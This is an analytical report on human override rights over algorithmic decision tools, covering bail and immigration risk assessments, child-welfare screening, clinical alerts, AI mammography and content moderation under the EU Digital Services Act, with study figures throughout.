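Virginia limited what the tool could recommend, but judges could still draw their own inferences from its output. Hiding the high scores would only partly solve this, because a judge who knows how the tool works can infer a high score when it makes no recommendation.

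Stevenson and Doleac also found that judges were systematically lenient with young defendants despite their high risk of reoffending. Youth raises the risk score, but courts have long treated it as a reason to punish less. This leniency is an error if the only aim is to predict crime, but it may be sensible if the judge is also deciding how much punishment someone deserves, which tests of predictive accuracy cannot determine.

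US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) made a tool one-sided in the opposite direction. Its Risk Classification Assessment recommended either detention or release for people the agency had arrested, until ICE removed the release recommendation in 2017. A Reuters investigation revealed the change the next year. An ICE spokesman confirmed it to Reuters and said staff could still override the tool.

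So officers kept their formal right to release people but could no longer cite a recommendation to do so. Albright cites Hausman (2024), which found that release rates fell by 50% after the change. ICE altered the tool's predictions at the same time, so the missing recommendation may not explain the whole fall.

The drop was apparently much steeper in New York. In 2020 the New York Civil Liberties Union and the Bronx Defenders, a legal aid organisation, sued over practices at ICE's office there. They alleged that before the change the office had released about 47% of the people the tool rated low risk, and that afterwards it released 3%. A federal judge issued a preliminary order that year requiring the office to consider each person individually. The order did not address the national design of the tool.

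The New York figures can't show how much of the fall the software caused, because an administration that removes a recommendation to release presumably wants fewer releases, and officers will have learned this in other ways too. But the rules on overrides stayed the same in 2017, so anyone who read only those rules would have missed the change.

### Allegheny County's unequal burden

Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, made overrides harder in one direction only. When someone phones its hotline to report possible child abuse or neglect, a call worker decides whether to send an investigator ("screen in") or not ("screen out"). Since August 2016, the Allegheny Family Screening Tool has helped with these decisions. It uses public records to estimate each child's risks of being reported to the hotline again and of being removed from the home. The worker sees the highest score for any child on the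 call, on a scale from 1 to 20.

If any child's score for removal is 18 or more, the tool labels the call a "mandatory screen-in". The worker can still screen it out with a supervisor's approval. Workers need no such approval to investigate a family with a low score.

De-Arteaga and colleagues excluded calls that the law requires the county to investigate. Among the rest, workers and their supervisors screened out 34% of the calls that carried the mandatory label, so the approval requirement evidently didn't prevent overrides. Calls that met the threshold led to an investigation 71% of the time, compared with 58% for similar calls before the tool. But workers began to see the score and to need approval at the same time, so the study can't show which of the two changed their behaviour. Comparing calls just below and just above the threshold might separate the two effects.

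A software fault then set some of the tool's inputs to zero, so workers sometimes saw a score that was too high or too low. No agency could ethically have shown workers wrong scores as a test. The researchers later calculated the correct scores and compared the workers' decisions with both these and the scores they had seen.

Workers noticed many of the errors. They screened in 66% of all calls that carried the mandatory label, but 57% of those that carried it by mistake. They did even better when scores were too low. When the tool showed a score between 11 and 15, workers screened in almost 60% of the calls whose true score was higher and about 30% of the others. Investigators then opened a case for more than half of the underrated families they visited, compared with 15% of the others in that range.

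Workers were therefore better at catching potential misses than potential false alarms. The supervisor requirement doesn't explain this difference, because it applied only to high scores, and the highest scores were the only ones at which workers screened out more of the overrated calls. At lower scores, where they could screen out a call on their own authority, they investigated overrated families about as often as correctly rated ones.

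Call workers did better here than the probation officers, probably because they heard the call itself and could open the public records that the tool had misread. They had also made these decisions without a score before 2016, and it's unclear whether staff hired since then would do as well. The comparison with probation is not quite fair, because a call worker who disagreed with a faulty score often only had to find information that the tool should have used. A probation officer who disagrees with a correctly calculated score has to know something that the tool was never designed to include.

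Workers screened in about 45% of calls both before and after the county introduced the tool, probably because the agency investigates as many families as it can. The tool changed which families were investigated. When an agency can't investigate more families, making it harder to screen out one makes it more likely that another goes without a visit.

De-Arteaga and colleagues found no sign of the racial pattern seen in Kentucky. After the tool came into use, investigations of calls above the threshold increased for both Black and white children, with a slightly larger increase for white children.

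### Mistakes that leave no record

None of the evidence on bail and detention can reveal needless detentions, although a new arrest can reveal a mistaken release. Probation is a partial exception because people under the closest supervision are still free enough to offend, so the federal studies could show that later arrests did not support most upward overrides. Spanish police who raise a VioGén level can't easily tell whether they were right, since a year without a new incident may mean that the protection worked or that the woman was never in danger.

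The gap can be large. Suppose a judge detains 300 of 1,000 defendants, and 70 of the 700 released commit a crime. The records are consistent with anything from 0 to 300 needless detentions, so the share of all 1,000 who would offend if released could be anywhere from 7% to 37%.

An audit of overrides is misleading because it can't show whether people who were detained would have committed a crime if released. Suppose judges detain 100 people against a recommendation to release and release 100 others against a recommendation to detain, and 20 people in each group would commit a crime if free. The audit will show 20 errors among the releases and none among the detentions, even though 80 of the detentions were needless. An agency relying on these records would conclude that judges should be allowed to override recommendations to release, but not recommendations to detain.

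The only mistakes bail judges hear about are releases that went wrong, so even a judge who starts out weighing mistaken releases and unnecessary detentions equally may become harsher with experience. This could have contributed to the decline in Kentucky, although nobody has tested it. Officials can also be blamed when a release goes wrong. Albright mentions a Milwaukee district attorney who faced calls for removal after a man released on low bail killed someone. Those calls came partly because the bail did not match the risk assessment.

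When courts assign cases to judges more or less at random, researchers can estimate how some detained defendants would have behaved if released. Suppose a strict judge releases 600 of every 1,000 defendants and 60 of them offend, while a lenient judge releases 900 of a similar 1,000 and 135 offend. If the lenient judge releases everyone the strict judge would, then 75 of the 300 additional people released offended, and the strict judge would have detained the other 225 needlessly. The method cannot estimate outcomes for the 100 people whom even the lenient judge detains, and it fails if the judges disagree about who is dangerous as well as about how much danger to accept.

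In child protection, by contrast, mistaken lowering tends to stay hidden. An investigation produces evidence about whether it was needed, so false alarms are relatively easy to count. In Allegheny, 63% of investigations before the tool was introduced and 56% afterwards ended without the county offering services or finding that the family already had an open case. A call that a worker screens out produces no such evidence unless somebody reports the family again or a child comes to obvious harm. The county would have to visit a random sample of screened-out families to estimate how many it should have investigated.

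## Clinical alerts and screening: who may recall and who may dismiss

Doctors dismiss most of the warnings that prescribing software shows them. An alert appears when a doctor orders a drug that may interact with another or that the patient has a recorded allergy to. Most alerts are soft stops, which the doctor can override. The software can flag an order but can't place one, so an override always changes the decision from withholding the drug to giving it.

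The US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ) reviewed research up to April 2023 in *Computerized Clinical Decision Support To Prevent Medication Errors and Adverse Drug Events*. The review cites 23 studies in which clinicians overrode between 46% and 96% of alerts. *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* (2026) reports that clinicians overrode 98.9% of 101,492 allergy alerts in 2023.

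The share of overrides that researchers judged appropriate ranged from 29% to 100%, depending on the type of alert. In other studies that AHRQ cites, between 8% and 83% of alerts were clinically relevant. A clinician with perfect judgement would override 92% of alerts at the low end of that range and 17% at the high end, so a high override rate is not evidence of carelessness. Clinicians' most common reasons for overriding include that the patient already tolerates the drug and that no reasonable alternative exists, which is information the software may not have. AHRQ finds that these systems are associated with fewer medication errors despite the overrides, but clinicians may get into the habit of dismissing alerts and miss the few that matter.

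### Harder alerts or fewer alerts

A hospital can make alerts harder to dismiss. *Effectiveness of the Prospective Prescription Review System in Reducing Irrational Prescriptions at a Tertiary Specialty Hospital* (2026) describes a system with three alert levels. The system intercepted the prescription in 96.9% of 3,427 mandatory alerts, 54.2% of 68,341 warnings and 1.0% of 52,146 reminders. The hospital did not assign the levels at random, so some of the difference may reflect how serious the problems were.

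AHRQ cites two randomised trials that support this. Both tested alerts against prescribing certain drugs with warfarin. A soft stop had no effect, while the nearly hard stop in the Philadelphia trial greatly reduced such prescribing. A review by Powers and colleagues (2018), *Efficacy and unintended consequences of hard-stop alerts in electronic health record systems*, found that hard stops usually improved care, but that some delayed treatment or led clinicians to work around them.

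Whether a hard stop, a block that nobody can dismiss, is worthwhile depends heavily on how often the alert is relevant. If 8% of alerts are relevant, a hard stop blocks 11.5 acceptable orders for each bad one. If 83% are relevant, it blocks one acceptable order for about every five bad ones. Hospitals should therefore reserve hard stops for their most accurate alerts, which are also the ones clinicians have least reason to dismiss.

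Showing fewer alerts avoids this trade-off. AHRQ describes a comparison of two commercial systems on the same patients. The system that used more information from each patient's record produced 93% fewer alerts and was better at identifying real problems. In two other studies, hospitals removed or changed inappropriate allergy alerts for penicillin and related antibiotics. Prescribing became safer, and severe allergic reactions did not increase.

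### The second-reader rule

Radiologists have long had a "second reader" rule for computer-aided detection (CAD), software that marks suspicious spots on medical images. The radiologist first reads the whole image without the marks and notes anything suspicious, then turns the marks on and looks again at each marked spot. They may add a finding because of a mark or reject the mark, but they must not drop a finding because the software didn't mark it.

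The US Food and Drug Administration's regulation on medical image analyzers reflects part of this rule. It describes software that directs a clinician's attention to parts of an image, and it excludes using the software to replace a qualified radiologist's review, sort cases by urgency or recommend a diagnosis. But no regulation can control what radiologists think when the software doesn't mark a spot that worried them.

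Radiologists may well have broken the rule in practice. Lehman and colleagues (2015), in *Diagnostic Accuracy of Digital Screening Mammography With and Without Computer-Aided Detection*, found that US radiologists detected 85.3% of breast cancers with CAD and 87.3% without it. Among radiologists who read mammograms both with and without CAD, sensitivity was significantly lower with it. If they had only added findings, sensitivity could not have fallen. They may have dismissed findings that CAD had not marked, or read less carefully because they expected the software to help, but the study was observational and can't show which.

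### Software that can only add scrutiny

Breast screening is the best place to study one-sided rights because both kinds of error leave a record. Recalling a woman for more tests escalates her case, and the tests show whether the recall was needed. Dismissing her images de-escalates it, and some of the cancers missed this way, called interval cancers, are found before the next screening. In many European programmes, two radiologists read every set of images, and disagreements go to a third radiologist or a meeting.

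*Prospective implementation of AI-assisted screen reading to improve early detection of breast cancer* (Ng, Oberije and colleagues, 2023) describes a Hungarian screening service where two radiologists first read the images without AI. If they decided against recall but the software flagged the images, another radiologist reviewed them and made the final decision. The software could only refer cases for this extra review. It could not recall anyone or cancel a recall.

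In the first seven months of routine use, the service screened 15,953 women. The ordinary process recalled 1,228 of them and found 238 cancers. The software flagged 1,186 of the others, and the extra radiologist recalled 48, of whom 11 had cancer. Cancer detection therefore rose by 5%, but the extra step also led to 37 unnecessary recalls and about 4% more reading. If the software could have recalled women by itself, recalls would have almost doubled.

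A stricter threshold would have been more efficient. Ng and colleagues calculate that it would have flagged 457 women, and that the radiologists would have recalled 24 of them and found 10 of the 11 cancers. The other 729 reviews led to another 24 recalls and found one cancer. Some of the researchers work for the company that makes the software. Follow-up lasted only two to nine months, too short to show how many cancers the extra radiologist wrongly dismissed.

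Results elsewhere have been less favourable. In *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* (2026), 10 of 115 cancers were found only by AI, but adding it to double reading increased recalls from 689 to 838. That is about 15 extra recalls for each extra cancer, compared with about four in Hungary.

Germany's PRAIM study tested a warning that appears while the radiologist is still reading the case. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) covers 461,818 women screened at 12 sites. For 260,739 of them, at least one radiologist used the AI viewer. The viewer's "safety net" applies to the roughly 1.5% of examinations that the software rates most suspicious. If the radiologist marks one of these as unsuspicious, the viewer displays a warning and shows where to look. The radiologist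 can then change the assessment or reject the warning.

| Safety net in the AI group | Examinations |
|---|---|
| Software rated the examination highly suspicious | 3,959 |
| Radiologist had marked it unsuspicious and saw a warning | 2,233 |
| Radiologist accepted the warning | 1,077 |
| Woman recalled after an accepted warning | 541 |
| Cancer found | 204 |

One warning in 11 led to a cancer diagnosis, for a total of 204 cancers. Eisemann and colleagues write that radiologists would otherwise have missed these cancers. But for more than half the women in the AI group, only one of the two radiologists used the viewer, and the other may have flagged some of the same images without help. So 204 is best treated as an upper limit on the number of cancers that would have been missed.

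After adjustment, radiologists found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women screened with AI and 5.7 per 1,000 screened without it, and the recall rate was slightly lower with AI. The adjustment was necessary because radiologists chose when to use the AI viewer. Some used it for images the software had tagged as normal and switched to their usual viewer for the rest, which left more of the cancers in the comparison group.

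More than half of the extra cancers were ductal carcinoma in situ, abnormal cells that have not spread beyond the milk ducts. The increase in invasive cancers, from 4.8 to 5.2 per 1,000, was small enough to be due to chance. Some of the in situ cancers would never have become dangerous, and a woman treated for one of those was treated unnecessarily, even though her case counts as a successful detection. A system that can only add scrutiny will tend to find more of these harmless cancers, so counting cancers alone makes it look better than it is.

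### What radiologists dismiss

Radiologists often rejected the software's warnings. In Hungary they recalled only 4% of the women it flagged, and in Germany they accepted 48% of its warnings. In Sweden's MASAI trial, radiologists were instructed to recall women in the highest risk group unless the finding was obviously false, but they recalled only 38.9% of them. US federal probation officers, by contrast, lowered the level of just six of the 3,356 people who scored high.

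Radiologists can look at the evidence behind a flag, and they often share difficult decisions with colleagues. Screening programmes also count unnecessary recalls, so radiologists answer for those as well as for missed cancers. Any of these could explain the difference. The accuracy of the flags matters too, as it does with drug alerts. The Hungarian software flagged 7.4% of all examinations for extra review, and fewer than 1% of those led to a cancer diagnosis. The German radiologists saw warnings on only 0.9% of examinations, and 9% of those warnings led to a cancer diagnosis.

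The right to dismiss flags also lets readers dismiss correct ones. *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening* (2026) used the records of 50,000 women from two British screening centres, whose later diagnoses were known. AI replaced one of the two radiologists, and 22 readers settled the disagreements. They corrected many of the software's mistaken recalls, but they also overruled its correct recalls of some women whose cancers came to light before or at the next screening. The study found the arrangement no worse overall than two human readers, within a margin of five percentage points.

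### Software that removes scrutiny

Software that can only add checks saves little work. PRAIM's viewer also tagged 59% of examinations in the AI group as normal. Radiologists still had to read these examinations and could recall the women, but they spent an average of 39 seconds on each, compared with 67 seconds on each of the others. Among the 154,891 examinations tagged normal, they recalled 1,905 women and found 20 cancers.

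Eisemann and colleagues calculated what would have happened if nobody had read the tagged images. Reading work would have fallen by 56.7% and recalls would have been 15% lower than without AI, while cancer detection would have been 16.7% higher. Compared with what the radiologists actually did, the programme would have missed 20 more cancers and avoided 1,885 unnecessary recalls. Counting only these errors, automatic dismissal is better unless missing a cancer is more than 94 times as bad as an unnecessary recall. Many women would probably say that it is, since most recalls end after a few more tests. But radiologists have to read images from about 7,700 women to find each extra cancer, and they could spend that time on other patients.

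MASAI took a less drastic approach, removing the second reading for most examinations but keeping the first. Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues (2025), in *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening...*, randomly assigned 105,934 Swedish women to standard double reading or AI-supported reading. In the AI group, software scored each examination from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those scoring 9 or less, and two read those scoring 10, which made up 7.2% of the total. For scores of 8 and above, the software also marked suspicious spots, but the radiologist turned on these marks only after an initial reading.

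Screening detected 338 cancers in the AI group and 262 in the other group, with 1,110 and 1,027 recalls respectively. Unnecessary recalls were almost equal, at 772 and 765, and radiologists did 44.2% fewer readings in the AI group. If readers work independently, removing one who can recall women should lower detection. Detection rose here because the software also supplied marks and showed the radiologists each examination's risk score. The trial tested all of these changes together, so it can't show what removing the second reading alone would have done.

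Detecting more cancers at screening is useful only if it prevents harm later. In *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening...*, Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) report the trial's main result as 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without it, a ratio of 0.88 (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18). This meets the trial's non-inferiority test, which allowed an increase of up to 20%, but it doesn't show that AI reduced interval cancers. Sensitivity was 80.5% with AI and 73.8% without it, and specificity was 98.5% in both groups.

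These rates amount to about 82 interval cancers in the AI group and 93 in the other group, or 11 fewer with AI, although screening with AI found 76 more cancers. It may have found many of the remaining 65 or so earlier than a later screening would have, while others might never have caused harm. Earlier detection is the more likely explanation for many of them, because most of the extra cancers were invasive and the mildest in situ type did not increase. Results from the next screening round would help to distinguish between the two explanations.

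### Does the direction of the right matter?

The table below compares each role's trade-off. The first two rows count only cases in which the software prompted another look, and the third is a calculation rather than a live test.

| Role of the software | Change in cancers found | Change in unnecessary recalls | Change in reading work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refers dismissed cases to another radiologist (Ng and colleagues) | +11 | +37 | About 4% more |
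| Warns a radiologist who has dismissed a case (Eisemann and colleagues) | Up to +204 | Up to +337 | 2,233 second looks |
| Dismisses cases tagged as normal (Eisemann and colleagues) | −20 | −1,885 | 56.7% less |
| Removes the second reading and adds scores and marks (Hernström and colleagues) | +76 | +7 | 44.2% less |

The rows can't be used to rank the designs, because the software, the women and the comparisons all differed. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* (2026) similarly advises against combining even the better trials, because they addressed different questions.

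The first three rows show the trade-off between missed cancers and unnecessary recalls that the error arithmetic predicts. MASAI did better than this trade-off allows because it changed how the radiologists read. Hernström and colleagues wanted the scores to make radiologists slower to recall low-risk women and less likely to overlook something in high-risk ones, which they called a "beneficial bias". This bias makes the radiologists less independent of the software, which is worthwhile only if the software is right often enough to make up for it.

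Radiologists kept the final say in every live design, but in practice they had less authority over dismissals where the software had already declared the images normal. A radiologist who finds one cancer in thousands of tagged examinations has little reason to search each one closely. PRAIM gives some evidence of this. Radiologists in the AI group found 1.3 cancers per 10,000 tagged examinations, while the comparison group found 2.3 per 10,000 in examinations the software had rated the same way. At that higher rate, the AI group would have found about 36 cancers instead of 20. The numbers are small and not adjusted for which radiologists read the images, so the gap may have another cause. Even if it is real, the loss of about 16 detections is much smaller than the likely gain from the safety net.

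In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch and colleagues (2023) tested whether radiologists show automation bias, the tendency to follow a system's output even when it is wrong. They gave 27 radiologists suggestions that supposedly came from AI, some of them deliberately wrong. The least experienced radiologists assessed about 80% of images correctly when the suggestion was right but only 20% when it was wrong. For the most experienced, the figures were 82% and 46%. The suggestions were visible from the start, so the study doesn't test the second-reader rule, but it supports having radiologists reach their own view first.

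Reading first without help protects patients only if radiologists remain good at it. *Augmentation or erosion* (2026), a review of AI in clinical reasoning, finds the strongest evidence of benefit in breast screening and colonoscopy, but there is also evidence from colonoscopy that doctors may lose skill. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń and colleagues, 2025) reports that doctors at four Polish centres found adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of colonoscopies before the centres introduced AI and in 22.4% of those done without AI afterwards. The study was observational, and changes in patients or workload may explain part of the fall.

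A comparable loss in breast screening could cancel the benefit of software that only adds scrutiny. PRAIM's safety net added at most 0.8 cancers per 1,000 women, while radiologists without AI found 5.7. The gain would disappear if radiologists who relied on the safety net began missing one in seven of the cancers they used to find, and it caught none of those. The fall in the Polish study was about one in five. Screening programmes could watch for this by regularly having radiologists read a random sample of images without the software.

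## Content moderation: automatic removal and human restoration

In the breast screening programmes, a radiologist made the final decision before anyone recalled or dismissed a patient. Large social media platforms mostly reverse this order. Software removes a post, and a person may review it only if the user complains. By then, the reviewer's main option is to restore the post.

The *Digital Services Act* (European Parliament and Council, 2022) requires large platforms to publish how often they remove content in the EU and how often they reverse those decisions. These reports show much more about removals than about harmful posts that nobody removed.

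### From detection to appeal

According to Meta's *Digital Services Act Transparency Report for Facebook* (2025), software compares a post with known violations and uses AI to estimate whether it breaks a rule. It may then remove the post, demote it (show it to fewer people), leave it alone or send it to a human reviewer. Posts that are severe, spreading fast or likely to break a rule go to the front of the reviewers' queue. Users and "trusted flaggers" (organisations that national regulators have approved) can also report posts.

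| Step | Who acts | What they can do |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | Software | Remove, demote, leave up or refer to a reviewer |
| Report | A user or trusted flagger | Only refer |
| Review | A human reviewer | Remove or leave up |
| Complaint about a removal | The user who posted, then the platform | The user can only refer; the platform can restore |
| Complaint about a post left up | The user who reported it, then the platform | The user can only refer; the platform can remove |
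| Outside dispute | An independent settlement body | Only recommend restoring or removing |

Someone handling a complaint about a removal has a lower-only right, and someone handling a complaint about a post left up has a raise-only right. Neither right can be used unless someone complains. In the first half of 2025, Facebook received only about one complaint for every 11 posts it removed in the EU, so the first decision was final for most removals.

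Software made most of those first decisions, accounting for 81% of Facebook's 23.8 million removals, or 66% if spam is left out. Its share was 94% for adult nudity but only 11% for violence and incitement, where the meaning of a post often depends on context. TikTok automates even more of its removals. It took down about 104 million uploads in the EU in the first half of 2026, 94.1% of them without human review (Social Media Today, 2026).

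### Why platforms remove first

A post can do serious damage while it waits for a reviewer, and removing it later can't undo the harm. Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) gives an idea of the scale. In the last quarter of 2025, Facebook, Instagram and Threads sent over 2.6 million reports of child sexual exploitation to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC), the US organisation that collects them. Meta also removed over 159 million scam advertisements in 2025, 92% of them before anyone reported them.

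Lack of staff is a weaker argument, at least for ordinary posts. Facebook's software removed about 8.5 million posts in the EU in six months, not counting spam. At one minute each, checking them all would take about 141,000 hours, which is full-time work for roughly 150 people over those six months. Meta has about 5,900 moderation staff for the EU, according to Social Media Today (2026). Difficult posts need longer than a minute, and reviewers would need to cover many languages, but even several times 150 reviewers would be a modest share of that staff.

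The main obstacle to requiring human approval before removal is delay. Waiting an hour for a reviewer is hard to defend when a post shows child abuse, but much easier to defend when it shows a nude painting. A platform could therefore let software remove the most dangerous material immediately and require a person's agreement for milder violations.

### Complaints in both directions

Facebook's figures for the EU in the first half of 2025 show how differently the two kinds of complaint end:

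| | Complaints | Decisions changed | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook removed the post | 2,253,559 | 786,034 restored | 35% |
| Facebook left the post up | 1,942,363 | 190,252 removed | 10% |

The shares are approximate because some restorations follow complaints from earlier periods. They don't show that Facebook wrongly removes more posts than it wrongly leaves up, because many people may report posts that they dislike but that break no rule, and then complain when Facebook leaves them up.

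Outside reviewers found a different pattern. Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report* (2026) covers a year of disputes about platforms including Facebook, Instagram, TikTok and YouTube. Where the centre could see the content, it disagreed with 52% of removals and 63% of decisions to leave a post up. For hate speech, the figures were 45% and 70%. These cases aren't a random sample either. Three civil society groups focused on hate speech submitted over 1,000 of the roughly 2,100 left-up posts the centre reviewed, and they presumably chose clear violations.

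The centre's decisions aren't binding. It sent the platforms more than 1,000 decisions on those three groups' cases but knows of only a handful that the platforms carried out. This process also can't begin until someone reports the harmful post, and perhaps nobody will in a group whose members all approve of it.

### Why a reversal rate is not an error rate

Maynard calculates in *DSA Appeals, By the Numbers* that large platforms fully or partly reversed their decisions in 39.1% of the 45.3 million complaints with published outcomes in the second half of 2025. Maynard calls this reversal rate the closest thing the Digital Services Act provides to a "self-graded error rate". It is a poor estimate of the error rate across all removals, because users choose which ones to contest.

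For every 1,000 posts that Facebook removed, users complained about roughly 95 and got 33 back. Suppose those 33 were the only mistakes among the 95. If users had complained about 55% of all wrongful removals, Facebook would have made 60 mistakes in total, an error rate of 6%. If they had complained about only 10%, it would have made 330, an error rate of 33%. The reversal rate, the share of complaints that led to a post being restored, would be 35% in both cases.

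The reversal rate can rank two kinds of removal in the wrong order. Facebook restored posts after 94% of complaints about cybersecurity removals and 17% of complaints about bullying removals. But few users contested the cybersecurity removals, so Facebook restored only 2.5% of all the posts it had removed for that reason, compared with 4.0% for bullying. Neither rate measures how many mistakes went uncontested.

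A reversal may not mean that the original decision was a mistake. Meta reports that it later reversed 4.1% of automatic actions on Facebook and Instagram, a figure it calls the "automation overturn rate", but cautions that not every restored post was removed in error and not every error leads to a restoration. Social Media Today (2026) reports that TikTok removed about 112 million pieces of content in the second half of 2025, 93.8% of them automatically, and rated 97.6% of automated decisions correct. That implies about 2.5 million mistaken automatic removals, yet by Maynard's figures TikTok reversed about 7.1 million decisions after complaints. Many of the complaints may have concerned other decisions, such as account bans, or TikTok may not count most reversals as mistakes.

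Platforms can measure their mistakes much better than bail courts can, because a reviewer can reread a removed post. Platforms could find false alarms by checking a random sample of removed posts, and misses by checking a sample of posts left up.

Meta audits random samples of its decisions and now publishes its "enforcement precision", the share of its enforcement actions that were correct. Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) puts this at around 91% worldwide on Facebook, so about 9% of actions were mistaken. At that rate, about 2.1 million of Facebook's EU removals in early 2025 would have been mistaken, 2.7 times as many as Facebook restored after complaints. This estimate is rough because the error rate and the removal count cover different places and periods.

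Meta also reports that it wrongly removed less than 0.1% of all content on Facebook and Instagram in one quarter. The two claims are compatible because most content is never removed. But users posted hundreds of billions of items in that quarter, and 0.1% of even 100 billion is 100 million. The larger percentage matters more to someone whose post has been removed, though the smaller one is reassuring to someone deciding whether to post.

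Overturn rates from outside dispute bodies are also hard to interpret, because they can include cases decided without examining the content. The European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026) reports that settlement bodies overturned 52% of the closed cases about Facebook, Instagram and TikTok in the first half of 2025. Maynard finds that 85.5% of decisions across all large platforms went against the platform in the second half. The higher figure doesn't necessarily mean that platforms' decisions got worse, because Appeals Centre Europe may decide for the user by default when a platform doesn't supply the disputed content. Such defaults made up 72% of its decisions. Platforms lost 88% of all the centre's decisions, but 59% of those in which it examined the content.

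### The human role in a complaint

Article 20(6) of the Digital Services Act requires platforms to decide complaints under the supervision of qualified staff and "not solely on the basis of automated means", according to the text reproduced by the law firm Hannes Snellman. The rule covers complaints about both removals and refusals to remove, but not the original decision. Software alone may therefore remove a post but not reject the user's complaint about it. The rule is separate from the oversight duties in the EU's AI Act.

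The wording leaves open how much the staff must do. It could be read as letting software propose an answer that a person then approves, and that approval might be little more than a formality. The median time for deciding a complaint on Facebook and Instagram is 0.9 hours, which is fast but doesn't show how carefully anyone looked at the post.

A second look is also less useful if the reviewer knows nothing that the software didn't. In October 2025, the European Commission preliminarily found that Meta did not let users challenge moderation decisions effectively (*Commission preliminarily finds TikTok and Meta in breach of their transparency obligations*, 2025). According to European Interest's *Commission*, appeals on Facebook and Instagram gave users no way to explain themselves or submit evidence. A user who had quoted a slur to condemn it, for example, could not explain that. The Commission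 also considered Meta's process for reporting illegal content confusing and discouraging. Meta denies breaking the law (Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, *EU*).

Users who complain also risk suspension. Maynard counts 1.65 million suspensions for "manifestly unfounded complaints" in the second half of 2025, almost all by YouTube, compared with 438 for manifestly unfounded reports. Some of those suspended may have been abusing the system, but the threat of suspension could also deter users with a good case.

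Users who lose a whole account have the least recourse. Appeals Centre Europe received more than 14,000 requests to review account suspensions, of which over 5,000 fell within its scope. Because platforms rarely supplied the content that led to the suspension, it could decide fewer than 150 of these cases on their merits, and it overturned 35% of those.

### A father's Google account

In *A dad took photos of his naked toddler for the doctor* (2022), Kashmir Hill of The New York Times reported that Mark, a San Francisco father, photographed his toddler's genitals so that a doctor could assess an infection. Two days later, according to Gizmodo, Google disabled Mark's account for "harmful content" and reported the photos to NCMEC, which forwarded the report to the police.

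Mark appealed, and a few days later Google refused without explanation. The police investigator concluded that no crime had occurred but had trouble telling Mark, whose phone number and email address no longer worked. Mark appealed again with the police report, but Google kept the account closed. A father in Houston, Cassio, lost a decade-old account in similar circumstances and couldn't get it back even after the police cleared him.

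People were already involved in the process, so adding a person would not have been enough. According to a copy of Hill's article in the AI Incident Database, Google's review team had also flagged one of Mark's videos. The digital rights group EFF reports that Google employees looked through his entire photo collection. Someone at Google evidently had the authority to restore the account and, by the second appeal, had evidence that was never available to the software.

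Google may reasonably close accounts on suspicion, because leaving an abuser's account open could put children in danger. That risk is a much weaker reason for keeping an account closed after the police have investigated and found no crime. Google could refuse to host the photos and still return the rest of the account.

The number of people in Mark's position is unknown. According to IAPP's *Google child abuse image detecting tool reports parents sending medical photos* (2022), Google disabled more than 270,000 accounts over child abuse material in 2021. If 99.9% of those decisions were correct, about 270 people lost their accounts by mistake.

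### Cross-check

Meta's cross-check programme gave some users far more protection against mistakes by sending their posts for extra review when the company's systems would otherwise have removed them. Meta says in *Requesting Oversight Board Guidance on Our Cross-Check System* (2021) that it built the programme to prevent over-enforcement. According to Engadget's *Meta's Oversight Board finds cross-check puts 'business concerns' ahead of human rights*, the programme covered millions of accounts, including those of celebrities and politicians, and allowed billions of views of posts that Meta would otherwise have taken down.

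Cross-check left a protected user's post up by default during review, so the user didn't have to notice a mistake or complain about it. An ordinary user's post is down while the user waits for a reviewer.

The Oversight Board, the independent panel that reviews Meta's moderation, examined Meta's cross-check programme after the Wall Street Journal revealed details of it. The board's 2022 opinion raised concerns about how Meta treats its most powerful users, but also recognised the problem of scale. Meta was making about 100 million enforcement attempts a day, according to the board's statement, reproduced in TipRanks' *Meta's Oversight Board criticizes cross-check program*. Even with 99% accuracy, that would mean a million mistakes daily.

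A large audience does not by itself justify this protection, because it increases the harm from leaving up a politician's incitement as well as the harm from wrongly removing a politician's post. Extra review before removal makes more sense where software is especially likely to be wrong, as it may be with journalists who quote extremists or doctors who post medical images. By that standard, Mark would have had a stronger case for extra review than most celebrities.

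### Fewer removals, then fewer reviewers

In January 2025, Meta decided to miss more violations so that it would remove fewer posts by mistake. It began requiring stronger evidence before its software could remove a post. It also focused automatic detection on illegal and severe violations and relied more on user reports for milder ones, so posts with milder violations now tend to stay up unless someone reports them.

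Meta's *Integrity Reports, First Quarter 2025* (2025) credits the changes with halving enforcement mistakes in the United States while leaving the amount of violating content largely unchanged in most areas. But a platform that removes half as many posts at the same error rate will also make half as many wrongful removals. Engadget's *Facebook sees rise in violent content and harassment after policy changes* (2025) reports that spam removals on Facebook did fall by half, from 730 million to 366 million. Removals for hateful content fell to 3.4 million, the lowest since 2018.

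Meta's *Integrity Reports, Second Quarter 2025* (2025) acknowledges that violent and graphic content increased on Facebook because of the company's efforts to reduce mistakes. EFF supported less reliance on automated flagging and more staff for appeals, but condemned Meta's simultaneous decision to allow more anti-LGBTQ+ speech. Requiring stronger evidence for removal protects all users from mistaken removals, while loosening a hate speech rule exposes particular groups to more abuse.

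Meta has since begun to move review from people to AI. Meta's *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (2026) promises "AI-first enforcement" wherever new systems consistently outperform the existing ones. In early tests on adult sexual solicitation, AI caught more than twice as much violating content as people did and made over 60% fewer mistakes. If those results hold up in use, the change will reduce both kinds of error, which adjusting thresholds cannot do. But software can also fail for everyone at once, and a bug in late 2025 briefly more than doubled Meta's wrongful removals.

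Meta's EU moderation staff fell from about 7,700 to about 5,900 between its two 2026 reports. TikTok's fell from 6,354 in October 2024 to 3,738 in the first half of 2026, despite a rise of 64 since the previous report. The Digital Services Act doesn't prevent such cuts. Virkkunen (2025) confirmed in *Answer given by Executive Vice-President Virkkunen on behalf of the European Commission* that it sets no specific rules on moderation resources.

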